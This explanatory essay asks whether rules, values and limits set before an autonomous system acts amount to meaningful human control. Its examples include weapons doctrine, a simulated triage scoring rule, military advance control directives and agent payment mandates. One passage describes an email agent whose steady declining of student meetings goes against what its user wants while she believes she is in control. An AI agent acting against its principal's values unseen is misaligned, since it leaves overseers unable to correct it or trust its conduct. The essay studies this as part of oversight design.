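# Whether human control exercised before deployment counts as meaningful human control

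## What it means to control a machine before it acts

Meaningful human control is control good enough that others can rightly hold a person responsible for what an autonomous system does, meaning a machine that carries out a task with little or no human help while it runs. Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase about weapons. Engineers and philosophers now also apply it to cars, hospital software and AI agents, but they still dispute what it requires. In particular, they dispute whether it is ever enough for people to give a machine rules, values and limits before it starts if they have no say while it acts.

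Suppose a hospital has more patients than beds and uses a machine to allot the beds. At seven in the morning, a doctor sets how much a patient's chance of survival should count, whether age should count at all, and whether six hours of waiting should move someone up the list. The machine then runs until evening and decides sixty cases. The doctor is on the wards all day, sees none of the decisions and could not change any of them. A patient whom the machine turned away dies. The question is whether the doctor controlled that decision, since her values settled it but she had never heard of the patient.

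The case is invented, but researchers have put health professionals in a position much like the doctor's. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, a study of people who work alongside such machines, gives the usual reason the answer matters. We expect humans to weigh moral values, so the human in the team is responsible, and it makes little sense to hold someone responsible who has no real control.

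### A phrase from the weapons debate

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while writing about British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, and had described letting it fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the ministers' promise needed spelling out, and set three requirements for every individual attack: the people responsible must know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; an operator must start the attack by a positive action;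 and the people responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

That paper had already addressed control exercised only in advance. Everyone assumes a human will set some parameters for any weapon, Article 36 wrote, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later, a British minister defended the automatic modes of some defensive weapons on the ground Article 36 had rejected. He told the Commons, "There is always a person involved in setting the parameters" (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

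Whether control before deployment is meaningful depends heavily on how much one instruction may cover. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes tied control to the single attack. They held that orders from high up the chain of command are not enough, and that a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. Heather Roff has since complained, in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that people misread the concept as a demand for a finger on the trigger. She says it always meant processes and rules, since nobody has physical control of an arrow or a missile after releasing it. The two positions are compatible, because a commander may lose contact with a weapon once it is on its way if a human judged that particular attack beforehand. By this standard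 a doctor could perhaps decide one admission in advance, but sixty admissions decided in one sitting, for patients who have not yet arrived, look much more like the standing orders that Roff and Moyes ruled out.

The phrase became less precise as it quickly spread. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reported that many states had welcomed the idea at a meeting that May. It also reported that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what the human was supposed to control. The vagueness was useful in diplomacy. According to Roff, Moyes said in private that he meant a "political concept" to get states to the negotiating table. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* said that the concept caught on at once, but nobody knew what it meant in practice.

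The phrase "meaningful human control" spread next to automated driving, and then to medicine. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) found that driving researchers had worked out scores for how much control each person around a vehicle has. Nobody had built a framework for healthcare, Calvert explains, because a clear human controller was always in charge. Surgical robots usually copy the surgeon's hands, and diagnostic software advises a clinician, who then decides. The bed machine runs for a day without such a controller. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the phrase to disaster response and emergency triage, and *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) applies it to the authorship of text and images that people make with generative AI.

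Thirteen years later, the disagreement about prior instructions remains. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) describes a range of human involvement, from a hand directly on the trigger to an engineer who writes part of the targeting code and is absent when the weapon fires. Some authors settle the question by definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. It argues that this conflicts with the purpose of autonomy and proposes to speak of command instead. Under that definition, the doctor lacks meaningful human control no matter what she told the machine beforehand. If the term is defined by responsibility, whether her instructions count as control is still open to argument.

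### Before the task and during it

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, drew the distinction that matters most here. Prior control is control that a person exercises only before a task, through rules, values or limits given to the system. Real-time control is control during the task: deciding, approving, overruling or stopping. Each has something the other lacks. A person who decides beforehand has time to think, but knows less about the situation, and the earlier the decision the less she knows. A person who decides on the spot can have all the facts and no time to weigh them. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. The doctor has only the first half of that.

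Van Diggelen and colleagues also hold that a machine may carry out a moral decision that a human has already made, so long as it makes none itself. A guided torpedo is the easy case, because the crew chose the target before launch. An intelligent naval mine that explodes when it detects the acoustic signature of a certain ship is harder. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is harder still. They admit that they cannot draw the boundary, and leave experts to judge whether a given machine has freedom in interpreting its orders. The bed machine would have almost nothing to interpret if its instruction were "longest wait first", but a lot if it were "give weight to frailty".

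An older vocabulary sorts systems by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of machine action:

- **In the loop:** the machine cannot complete the action until a human acts. The Patriot anti-missile system can select a target by itself, but somebody has to press "Confirm" before it engages.
- **On the loop:** the machine acts unless a human stops it. Phalanx, a gun system for shooting down incoming fire, selects and engages targets once a crew has activated it, and the crew can press "Abort".
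- **Off the loop:** nobody can guide or overrule the machine once it has started. The naval mine belongs here, if its crew has no means of switching it off.

The two missile-defence examples come from The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes the off-the-loop position as one where humans are absent from the process. That is too strong for the bed machine, since a human wrote its priorities that morning. The problem is the word "loop", which, as *Principles into Practice* points out, can refer to anything from high-level strategy to second-by-second operation. A claim about human involvement is ambiguous unless it specifies which loop it means. The doctor is off the loop when the machine allots a single bed, but if she reads the log each evening and changes her answers the next morning, she is in a slower, daily loop.

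*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent defence of control in advance, centres on that slower loop. A person sets out purposes, boundaries and values for an AI agent, lets it run, inspects what it did and revises the instructions. Unlike the doctor's machine, the agent also has instructions to hand a case back to a human when certain triggers occur, so the paper does not defend prior control alone.

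### When nothing else is available

Sometimes a person cannot take part while the machine acts. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons from military practice. The connection may fail because the robot is in a tunnel or an enemy is jamming the signal. Events may move too fast, as in defence against hypersonic missiles. Or there may be too many machines for the available people, as with a swarm. *Meaningful human command* (2023) adds that events can also be too slow, since nobody stays well informed when nothing happens for weeks. It suggests "advance control directives", in which a person authorises actions for a future situation that they could not follow live.

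Even when a person formally has a say, they may have little control. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that spots an enemy vehicle and predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone asks its operator for permission to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires. Six noncombatants die. A longer window would have helped, as would a better decision weeks earlier about what the drone should do if it got no answer.

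These reasons differ in strength. Nobody can communicate with a robot whose signal an enemy has jammed. In the running example in Baum and colleagues, by contrast, a research-group leader hands her correspondence to an AI agent that deals with dozens of items an hour. She could control it in real time by approving every message, but she would then be making each decision herself, which is what she wanted to escape. The hospital case is closer to hers. The doctor is in the building, and many admissions would allow a minute's thought. Only the number of decisions and her other work keep her from making each one herself. Someone who defends the bed machine therefore cannot argue that deciding in advance is necessary, and has to show that what the doctor decided calmly at seven is good enough, or better than what she would decide under pressure at three in the afternoon.

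### Three questions in one

"Does the doctor control the machine?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the beds go where she would have wanted, whether she is responsible for where they go, and whether she feels in control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of control as a match between wishes and outcomes. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which does not require direct influence over the machine. If the sixty patients end up where the doctor's values would have put them, she has achieved her goal, whether or not she watched. But two features of the account count against her being in control. Control includes the ability to re-set goals, and she cannot do that before tomorrow. Control is also relative to a person and a level, so if the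 hospital quietly adjusts her weights to keep two beds free, it may be in control of its beds while she has lost control of hers.

A doctor is not automatically responsible for a machine's decisions just because they match what she wanted. Suppose a fault made the machine ignore her answers and run on factory settings that happened to agree with her. The beds would go where she wanted, but her answers would have had no effect. People can also be blamed for outcomes they could not control. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe an automated car that suddenly hands a difficult situation on the highway to its driver, who has neither the time nor the awareness to deal with it. The driver becomes the scapegoat for a design fault, a position known as a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets instructions in advance must answer for the results even if she could not have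 foreseen them, which is different from deserving blame. Whether the doctor's morning session is enough to make her answerable is a philosophical question. The best-known tests are tracking (whether the machine responds to the right human reasons) and tracing (whether its actions lead back to someone who understands it).

The feeling of control is the least reliable guide to the other two. In the correspondence example, the agent declines meetings for a week, each time with a decent reason. Most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares a great deal about her students and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but until she looks, she may feel fully in control. Baum and colleagues concede that written instructions and regular inspections can produce this illusion by themselves.

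People may also not feel in control even when their instructions are working. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers into a virtual-reality search-and-rescue mission with dog-shaped robots. Some of the soldiers said that control should not create more work, such as approving many of a robot's activities, and the researchers took this as a reason to invest in prior control. But participants also said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight made them feel less in control, and a machine that follows instructions given in the morning is out of sight all day. The study was small and tested an early design, so it cannot settle much, but the remarks suggest that prior control could reduce the workload without removing the unease. The researchers propose separate measures for later tests: questionnaires and interviews for the experience of control, a check on whether the person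 had the expertise, time and information to decide well, and a judgement in hindsight on whether the team's behaviour fitted the person's values.

Many writers on weapons would object to treating the doctor as the only human who matters, because they spread control over a system's whole life. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, says that designers exercise control when they choose training data and lay out the screen, commanders when they decide where, when and against what a weapon may operate, and operators when they guide, watch and stop it. The operators may have the least control of the three. Roff and Moyes also wanted control before, during and after the use of force, but they would not let a human at one level make up for missing judgement at another. The danger in spreading control is that, with enough people involved, it is always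 possible to point to somebody who had some. In the hospital, those people include the company that built the machine, the managers who bought it and the doctor who answered its questions at seven. The company chose the questions, and if none of them concerned patients who live alone, the doctor had no way to tell the machine that such patients matter to her.

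## How instructions given in advance become decisions

The doctor in the hospital example has to put her values into a form that the machine can use later, when she is busy on the wards. She can do this in roughly three ways. She can answer questions about what matters to her, which designers then use to give every patient a score. She can set limits on when, where and on whom the machine may act. Or she can sign an authorisation for a particular job, with conditions. These methods can be combined, but each leaves a different part of the decision to someone or something else.

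### Answers turned into a score

Value elicitation means asking a person what should count in a decision, so that designers can write the answers into a machine's rules. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) says designers can do this once, at intervals or continuously. One method is to make people choose between cases and then infer their values from their choices. Later triage experiments at the same Dutch research institute, TNO, asked people directly what should count.

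*Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic, with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited treatment at home. Before working with the machine, each participant answered questions about four patient characteristics: age, gender, marital status and profession. They first said whether the characteristic should matter when intensive-care beds are scarce. If they said yes, they gave a direction, for example whether people under 60 should be more or less eligible than people over 60. The questionnaire therefore allows three positions on each characteristic and can distinguish at most 81 sets of values.

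Software turned the answers into a personal scoring rule on the spot, and the rule ran in two versions of the task. In the pre-instructed design, the person states values beforehand and the machine then decides every case. In the divided-work design, person and machine split the patients, and the person can change the split. The scoring works like this:

1. Symptoms give a base score of 1 if they are mild, 2 if moderate and 3 if severe.
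2. The machine gives the patient a mark between −1 and +1 for each of five characteristics: fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status. It adds the five marks and divides by five. The result is a priority score between −1 and +1, which it adds to the base score.
3. A total of 3 or more means intensive care, 2 to under 3 means the ward, and below 2 means home.

If the participant said that gender, marital status or profession should matter, a patient in the favoured group gets +1 and a patient in the other group gets −1. If the participant favours the old, a patient's age scores −1 up to 20, −0.5 from 21 to 40, 0 from 41 to 60, +0.5 from 61 to 80, and +1 over 80. These scores are reversed if the participant favours the young. Fitness scores range from −1 for very low to +1 for very high.

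Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who would put older patients before younger ones, women before men, married people before single people, and care workers before other professions. Two patients arrive, both with moderate symptoms and low fitness.

| | Librarian, 28, single man | Nurse, 62, married woman |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
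| Gender | −1 | +1 |
| Marital status | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of marks | −4 | +3 |
| Priority score (sum ÷ 5) | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Symptoms | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Place | Home | Ward |

The librarian would have had a ward bed based on his symptoms alone, but he is sent home because of his priority score. Low fitness accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.8 points he loses, and the participant's values account for the rest. The nurse gets a ward bed, as she would have based on her symptoms alone.

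That difference comes from the cut-offs. A severely ill patient has a base score of exactly 3, and intensive care starts at exactly 3, so any negative priority score, even the smallest possible (−0.1), sends that patient to the ward. A severely ill patient with low fitness and neutral marks on everything else scores 2.9 and goes to the ward even if all three intensive-care beds are empty. Low fitness is at least a medical reason, since a frail patient may not survive intensive treatment. But if the participant puts women first, a severely ill man of 50 with average fitness and no other marks scores 2.8 and also goes to the ward.

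A moderately ill patient can almost never move up to intensive care, because that requires a priority score of +1, which means the top mark on all five characteristics. For the participant in the example, only a married care worker over 80 in superb physical condition would qualify. In practice, a favourable mark only cancels out unfavourable ones. A participant who says that married people should have priority has therefore mostly told the machine to take beds away from single people, which she may not have intended.

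Answering "no" to whether a characteristic should count removes it from the score only for gender and marital status, where the mark is then 0. For age and profession, the machine instead uses the values in the hospital guidelines, which favour the young and health workers who caught the virus on duty. Fitness counts in every case, and nobody asked the participants about it. A severely ill 65-year-old with average fitness and an ordinary job would score 2.9 and miss intensive care because of her age, even under the instructions of a participant who had said that age should not count. If she were five years younger, she would score 3.0 and get the bed. This design is defensible because a physician has to follow the guidelines whatever she thinks of them, but the decision then carries out the guidelines' values rather than the physician's.

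The designers made other choices that the participants' answers did not determine. Participants compared people under 60 with people over 60, and the designers applied that one answer to five age bands. If a participant only wanted the over-60s to wait, the machine also ranks a 15-year-old above a 35-year-old. Participants could not say how much a characteristic should count, so they could not ask for gender to be only a tie-breaker. If gender counts at all, a man and a woman differ by 0.4 points, while a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old differ by 0.1.

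### The same values under a different rule

An earlier version of the rule shows how much depends on such choices. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* used the same base scores of 1 to 3, and each of four answers, on age, profession, gender and whether the patient had children, could raise or lower a patient's score by 0.25. Fitness did not affect the score, and "no priority" actually meant that the machine ignored the characteristic. The cut-offs, 2.5 for intensive care and 1.5 for the ward, were halfway between the base scores, so small adjustments for values could not change the outcome set by a patient's symptoms.

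| Symptoms | 2021 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Intensive care, or the ward if the answers take off 0.75 or more | Intensive care, or the ward if the priority score is negative |
| Moderate | Ward; intensive care if the answers add 0.5 or more; home if they take off 0.75 or more | Ward; intensive care only with a priority score of +1; home if the priority score is negative |
| Mild | Home, or the ward if the answers add 0.5 or more | Home, or the ward with a priority score of +1 |

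Under the 2021 rule, it takes three unfavourable marks, with nothing to offset them, to change the decision for a severely ill patient. But values can raise a patient's priority much more easily. If the nurse from the worked example has children, she gets all four favourable marks, scores 3 and goes to intensive care with moderate symptoms. A severely ill young man without children or a medical job gets all four unfavourable marks, scores 2 and goes to the ward. Under the 2025 rule, both would go to the ward.

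It is hard to say which of the two rules is more faithful to the participant. She said who should come first among patients competing for scarce beds, but not how many social characteristics it should take to outweigh severe symptoms, which is arguably the most important value question in the exercise. The size of the steps and the position of the cut-offs determine that number. The researchers built both rules for a simulation, not for real patients, but any score of this kind needs weights and cut-offs from somewhere.

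Two patients can also have the same score when only one bed is free. In the 2021 experiment, the divided-work machine passed both patients to the person, while the pre-instructed machine gave the bed to the first patient. The 2025 divided-work machine handed over patients whose scores were within half a point of each other. It also alerted the person when a full unit forced it to give a patient less care than the score called for, and let the person take the case. The 2025 pre-instructed machine simply moved the patient down a level, from intensive care to the ward or from the ward to home.

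Both designs score patients the same way, so the pre-instructed machine is no better at judging hard cases than the machine that hands them to a person. It decides them because no person is available to do so. Since it decides on patients as they arrive and the rule reserves no beds for worse cases, a patient who scores 3.0 at eight o'clock can get the last intensive-care bed, leaving none for a patient who scores 4.0 at nine.

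### Limits on time, place and target

People who send out a weapon they cannot recall usually rely on limits. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, describes the main ones for off-the-loop weapons. Some limits come from the hardware. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one without a visible-light camera cannot pick out people by race. The people who deploy the weapon set other limits by choosing the area and the hour, and they can program it to switch itself off an hour after launch.

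Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. Its users can compensate by keeping it away from building sites and farmland, or by sending it out at night, when enemy tanks are still deployed but farmers are at home. These precautions are meant to keep the weapon from encountering vehicles it would mistake for tanks, and they don't improve its ability to recognise them.

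Users can also limit the type of target. They can require a certain shape, engine noise and weight, set how confident the system must be before it fires, upload a list of markings that rule out an attack, and decide whether all the sensors must detect a match or only some. Wood points out that the right setting depends on the terrain. A tank on soft ground causes little or no vibration, so a weapon that requires a signal from every sensor might never fire there. Its users therefore have reason to switch the vibration sensor off. They have reason to add a sensor where many kinds of heavy vehicle mix.

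Wood imagines a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends an autonomous weapon to do it. The soldier has not picked out any particular vehicle and may not know how many there are. He limits the attack to that square, to an hour when most civilians are away, and to a target profile that excludes cars. Within those limits, the weapon could hit some or all of the armoured vehicles, and perhaps a bulldozer whose driver is working late. Wood argues that the soldier keeps meaningful control of the weapon if he knows it well enough to set sensible limits.

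A score and a set of limits therefore let people predict different things. Anyone who has a participant's answers, a patient's details and the number of free beds can calculate where the triage machine will send that patient. The limits on the weapon show which vehicles it should not hit, but they aren't enough to calculate which one it will hit. The doctor could set similar limits on the triage machine, letting it fill only ward beds, only for adults and only until six in the evening. This would keep it out of the intensive-care unit but wouldn't settle which adults get a bed. She would still need a rule for that, or she would have to accept whatever rule the machine came with.

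Limits on time and place fail when the forecast behind them is wrong. A limit that assumes no farmers will be present at night could fail in the week of the harvest. Limits on target type have a different weakness, because each added condition lowers the risk of hitting a bulldozer but raises the risk of missing a tank. When users switch off a sensor so that the weapon works on soft ground, they remove one of the checks that protected the bulldozer. Wood accepts that mistaken strikes remain possible even with careful settings, as they do with a grenade thrown into a building. He also rules out weapons that keep learning after launch. That seems right, since people set limits to suit the system they tested, and a system that keeps learning may come to behave differently.

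### Authorisations signed in advance

An authorisation may contain rules and limits like those above, but it also records who gave permission, for what and on which terms. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) sets out such a procedure for military systems, called advance control directives. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Advance care directives appeared in the 1970s, when people wanted to avoid tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. Devitt concedes that they have a poor record in medicine, but thinks the method may suit machines better, because users can restrict what a machine does and it will not change its mind about the agreement.

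Most of the work happens before the commander signs the orders. The commander runs the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They slow the simulation down if the real system acts too fast for humans to follow, and speed it up if the system spends weeks crossing an ocean with little happening. From this they work out which situations the machine may face, what should trigger an action and which sequence of steps it may carry out. Orders to a machine have to spell out many more options than orders to human soldiers, which can be short because soldiers interpret them.

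Once the machine is out of contact, it compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the steps that the commander authorised for the closest match. It keeps a record, which the commander receives when the connection returns and uses to help plan the next directive.

Devitt wants particular people to be answerable, not the planning team as a whole. The commander who prepares and signs the directive needs intimate knowledge of the system. Higher commanders need to understand, at least in summary, the directives of the systems under them, and she suggests as a general rule that they accept ultimate responsibility for deployment. A signature counts only if the commander had the relevant facts, a condition Devitt takes from medicine, where misleading or insufficient information undermines a patient's directive.

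She lists nine things that a directive might contain, and leaves the details to each country:

- a description of the system
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it can cope with
- the authorised types of mission
- the legal framework
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- a division of responsibility between the manufacturer and the people who use the system
- safety procedures
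- plans for recovering a damaged machine
- records for later review

The list doesn't specify when the directive lapses. Devitt says that a directive governs a specified period during which nobody can intervene, and a country could write an end date into the terms of the mission. But she describes no procedure for withdrawing an outdated directive. This matters because the machine may be out of reach when somebody wants to withdraw the directive.

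Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases that AI agents make on a user's behalf, is a civilian version of the signed authorisation. Earlier payment systems relied on a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent makes the purchase, according to the AP2 documentation, it becomes uncertain whether the user authorised that particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if the transaction is wrong or fraudulent.

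The protocol uses a signed record called a mandate. In the current AP2 specification, a Checkout Mandate covers the purchase, a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment, and each has a receipt. Either side can use these records as evidence in a dispute. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, a mandate is open until the contents of the cart are final, and then it is closed. Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, use different names, including "Intent Mandate" for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

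Version 0.1 of AP2 concentrated on purchases made with the user present. According to the vendor Eco, version 0.2 added a separate autonomous mode for purchases made while the user is absent. By the end of May 2026, Google had transferred the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys.

Worldline, a payment company, gives an example of an absent buyer. A consumer wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers that a shop will release next Tuesday. She signs a mandate that lets her agent buy them from that shop as soon as they come out, if the price is under €250. On Tuesday the agent sees the release, checks the price, creates the remaining mandates and pays, even if she is asleep.

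This mandate covers much less than a military directive. It specifies one product, one shop, one day and one price, and a computer can check all four. In Eco's account of a purchase with the user present, a screen separate from the agent shows the user the mandate and collects the signature, so the user does not rely on the agent's description of its own powers. The company that supplies the payment credential then verifies the signed mandate, and the merchant checks that the order matches the one it created. Under an advance control directive, by contrast, the machine itself compares the situation with its authorisation while out of contact with anyone else.

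A user can also limit how long a mandate lasts. *Agents of Commerce* lists timing among the rules a user can set, alongside price and item attributes. Even so, the sneaker order doesn't specify a size, whether €250 includes delivery, or whether the permission still holds if the shop postpones the release to Wednesday. A more careful buyer could add these details, but the signature would be equally valid without them, because it proves that the consumer agreed to the terms, not that they describe what she wanted.

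### Where advance instructions fail

Nobody can list every case in advance, but a machine will still do something when it meets a case outside the list. As published, the 2025 triage rule does not provide for a patient who qualifies for intensive care when both intensive care and the ward are full. Presumably the patient goes home, since only home treatment has unlimited room. The question about marital status compared married people who have children at home with people who have none, so a widower raising two children fits neither description. Devitt describes a harder case in which an autonomous ship on a secret mission passes a stranded vessel with people on board. If the ship's directive covers only surveillance, it will probably sail on. Devitt therefore insists that commanders take responsibility for what their machines do and fail to do.

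Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that a machine has to improvise when its instructions give no clear answer, and that the result may go against the values of the person it is supposed to follow. In simple machines the improvisation is a default, such as giving the bed to the first patient. Somebody chose that default, and the person whose values are at stake may not know it exists. Designers can program the machine to return unclear cases to a human, as the divided-work design does, but this only helps if somebody is available to take them.

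Instructions can also conflict. Van den Bosch and colleagues ask what a physician should do under guidelines that favour younger patients and also fitter ones, when she has to choose between a fit old patient and an unfit young one. Adding these factors into a single score can hide the conflict without resolving it. Suppose a fit 70-year-old and an unfit 30-year-old are both severely ill, and the score uses the guideline values for age. The older patient gets −0.5 for age and +0.5 for fitness, the younger one gets the reverse, and both score 3. If one intensive-care bed is left, it goes to whichever patient the machine processes first, so the outcome depends on chance or on when the ambulances arrive.

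Some conflicts between values can't be reduced to a sum. van der Waa and colleagues imagine a surgical robot that detects a complication during an operation. Treating it would save the patient but might leave him with a quality of life he had earlier said he did not want, so his welfare conflicts with his own decision. The robot reminds the surgeon of what the patient said and explains how each option would affect the patient, and the surgeon decides. Without a surgeon present, someone would have had to rank the two values before anyone had seen the complication.

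Circumstances change after the person has given the instruction. The triage participants said what should count when intensive-care beds are scarce, but the machine applied their answers from the first patient on, when every bed was free. People also adjust their aims during a shift. According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, a participant might send a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive-care bed for somebody worse, and their machines could not adapt to such a change. The obvious remedy is to ask people again from time to time, but the machine gives no signal when a person's values have changed, and van der Waa and colleagues count the difficulty of knowing when to ask among the main drawbacks of the method.

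A machine may also misjudge its circumstances. Devitt describes a ground robot that classifies an object as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence, when an opponent has put up cardboard wheels to fool it. The commander permitted an attack on trucks, so the robot could carry out every later step exactly as authorised and still attack a decoy. Careful drafting offers little protection against this, because the error is in matching the directive to the situation.

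Finally, people often state their values too coarsely. "Older patients first" could express respect for the old, a belief that they need more help, or a wish to correct for a system that neglects them, and each would support a different rule for an 85-year-old with little chance of survival. Van den Bosch and colleagues came to think that their direct questions had not prompted enough reflection, and suggested using conversations or realistic situations instead. Better questions would help, but more detailed instructions create problems too. Van der Waa and colleagues note that a machine may be unable to apply a principle that is too abstract, and that a principle that is too fixed will probably fail under new conditions. If the doctor replaces "give weight to frailty" with forty precise clauses, the machine will have less to interpret, but the clauses can contradict each other, and all of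 them will be based on what she knew about the hospital at seven in the morning.

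## Whether rules set in advance keep a person in control and responsible

Suppose the doctor answers every question carefully, and the machine applies her answers as its designers intended. It later sends a severely ill 50-year-old man to the ward instead of intensive care, and he dies there. His family want to know who made that decision. The doctor never saw him, the designers only wrote a rule to carry out her values, and the machine cannot be blamed. If no human can rightly be blamed either, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap.

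Writers disagree about how common such gaps are. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract that uses a fatal triage error as its example, describes two camps. Some writers think ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness already cover the vast majority of cases. Others think nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so blaming a person for it is unjust unless someone has suitably constrained the machine. Both camps need an account of control, the first to work out who is to blame and how much, and the second to prevent gaps.

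### Tracking and tracing

Much of the later debate starts from the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which is based on older work on free will. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in trouble in the street may know that he should help and still be unable to go out. Few people would blame him, because he cannot act on the reason to help. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and they turn the two requirements into conditions for designers.

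The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts around it. "Respond" has a strict sense here, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, that depends on what the system would do if things were different. For example, a weapon that correctly reports no children near a target meets this standard only if it would have reported children had there been any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no mistakes, but most of the wolves had stood in snow, and the software had learned to look for snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

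The same test applies to values. The faulty bed machine's factory settings happened to agree with the doctor, so she got every result she wanted. But the machine did not track her reasons, because the patients would have gone to the same beds if she had answered differently. A working machine passes the test only for the characteristics on its questionnaire.

The tracing condition requires that a system's actions lead back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver. He is unfit to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Responsibility can therefore rest on a decision made hours before the harm, which supports the case for prior control. But the driver knew what alcohol does, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the same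 person be able to understand both what the machine can do and that others may rightly blame her for what it does.

A gap opens when different people hold these two kinds of understanding, even if nobody has bad intentions. The programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The 2025 triage rule could easily produce the same situation in a hospital. Its designers knew how little it takes to move a severely ill patient to the ward, but a doctor who had seen only the questionnaire would be ready to take the blame without knowing this.

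Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that the autonomous weapons of the time would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Such weapons could not follow the reasoning about necessity, discrimination and proportionality that international law requires. They also could not adapt to their circumstances, for example by distinguishing civilians who seem to have taken up arms from other civilians. Machines have since become far better at recognising their surroundings, and the theory allows that a future weapon could meet the condition.

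Roorda had argued that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedure before launch, even if nobody is involved when it attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control without being close to the act in space or time, but they object that a procedure does not give anybody the understanding that tracing requires. Drawing on the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to assess before each launch: the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for closer supervision, the chances of switching it off in time, its resistance to enemy tampering, and the training of its operators. A general may be unable to assess all this even if she is ordered to take responsibility for it.

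### Whose reasons, and which

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they could be the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's. A self-driving car should obey the traffic rules, not its driver's private interpretation of them. Likewise, when the 2025 triage machine followed the hospital guidelines on age against a participant's wishes, it tracked the reasons of whoever wrote the guidelines. The machine may therefore have been under meaningful human control, though not the participant's.

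Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found a further ambiguity. "Reason" can mean a motivating reason, which is what moves someone to act, or a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Researchers who turned tracking into engineering requirements mostly wrote about intentions, plans and goals, which concern motivation. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theory owes its appeal to Fischer and Ravizza. On their view, a drug addict with very strong motives still lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop.

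The difference between motivating and normative reasons matters for value elicitation. Suppose a doctor ranks patients over 80 last because she wrongly believes that none of them survive intensive care. A machine that copies her answer follows her motivating reason but not the normative one. Designers can hardly avoid this, because they cannot measure what truly counts in favour of giving someone a bed, and a doctor's answers are some of the best evidence they have. Still, reproducing those answers faithfully is not enough for tracking in Veluwenkamp's sense.

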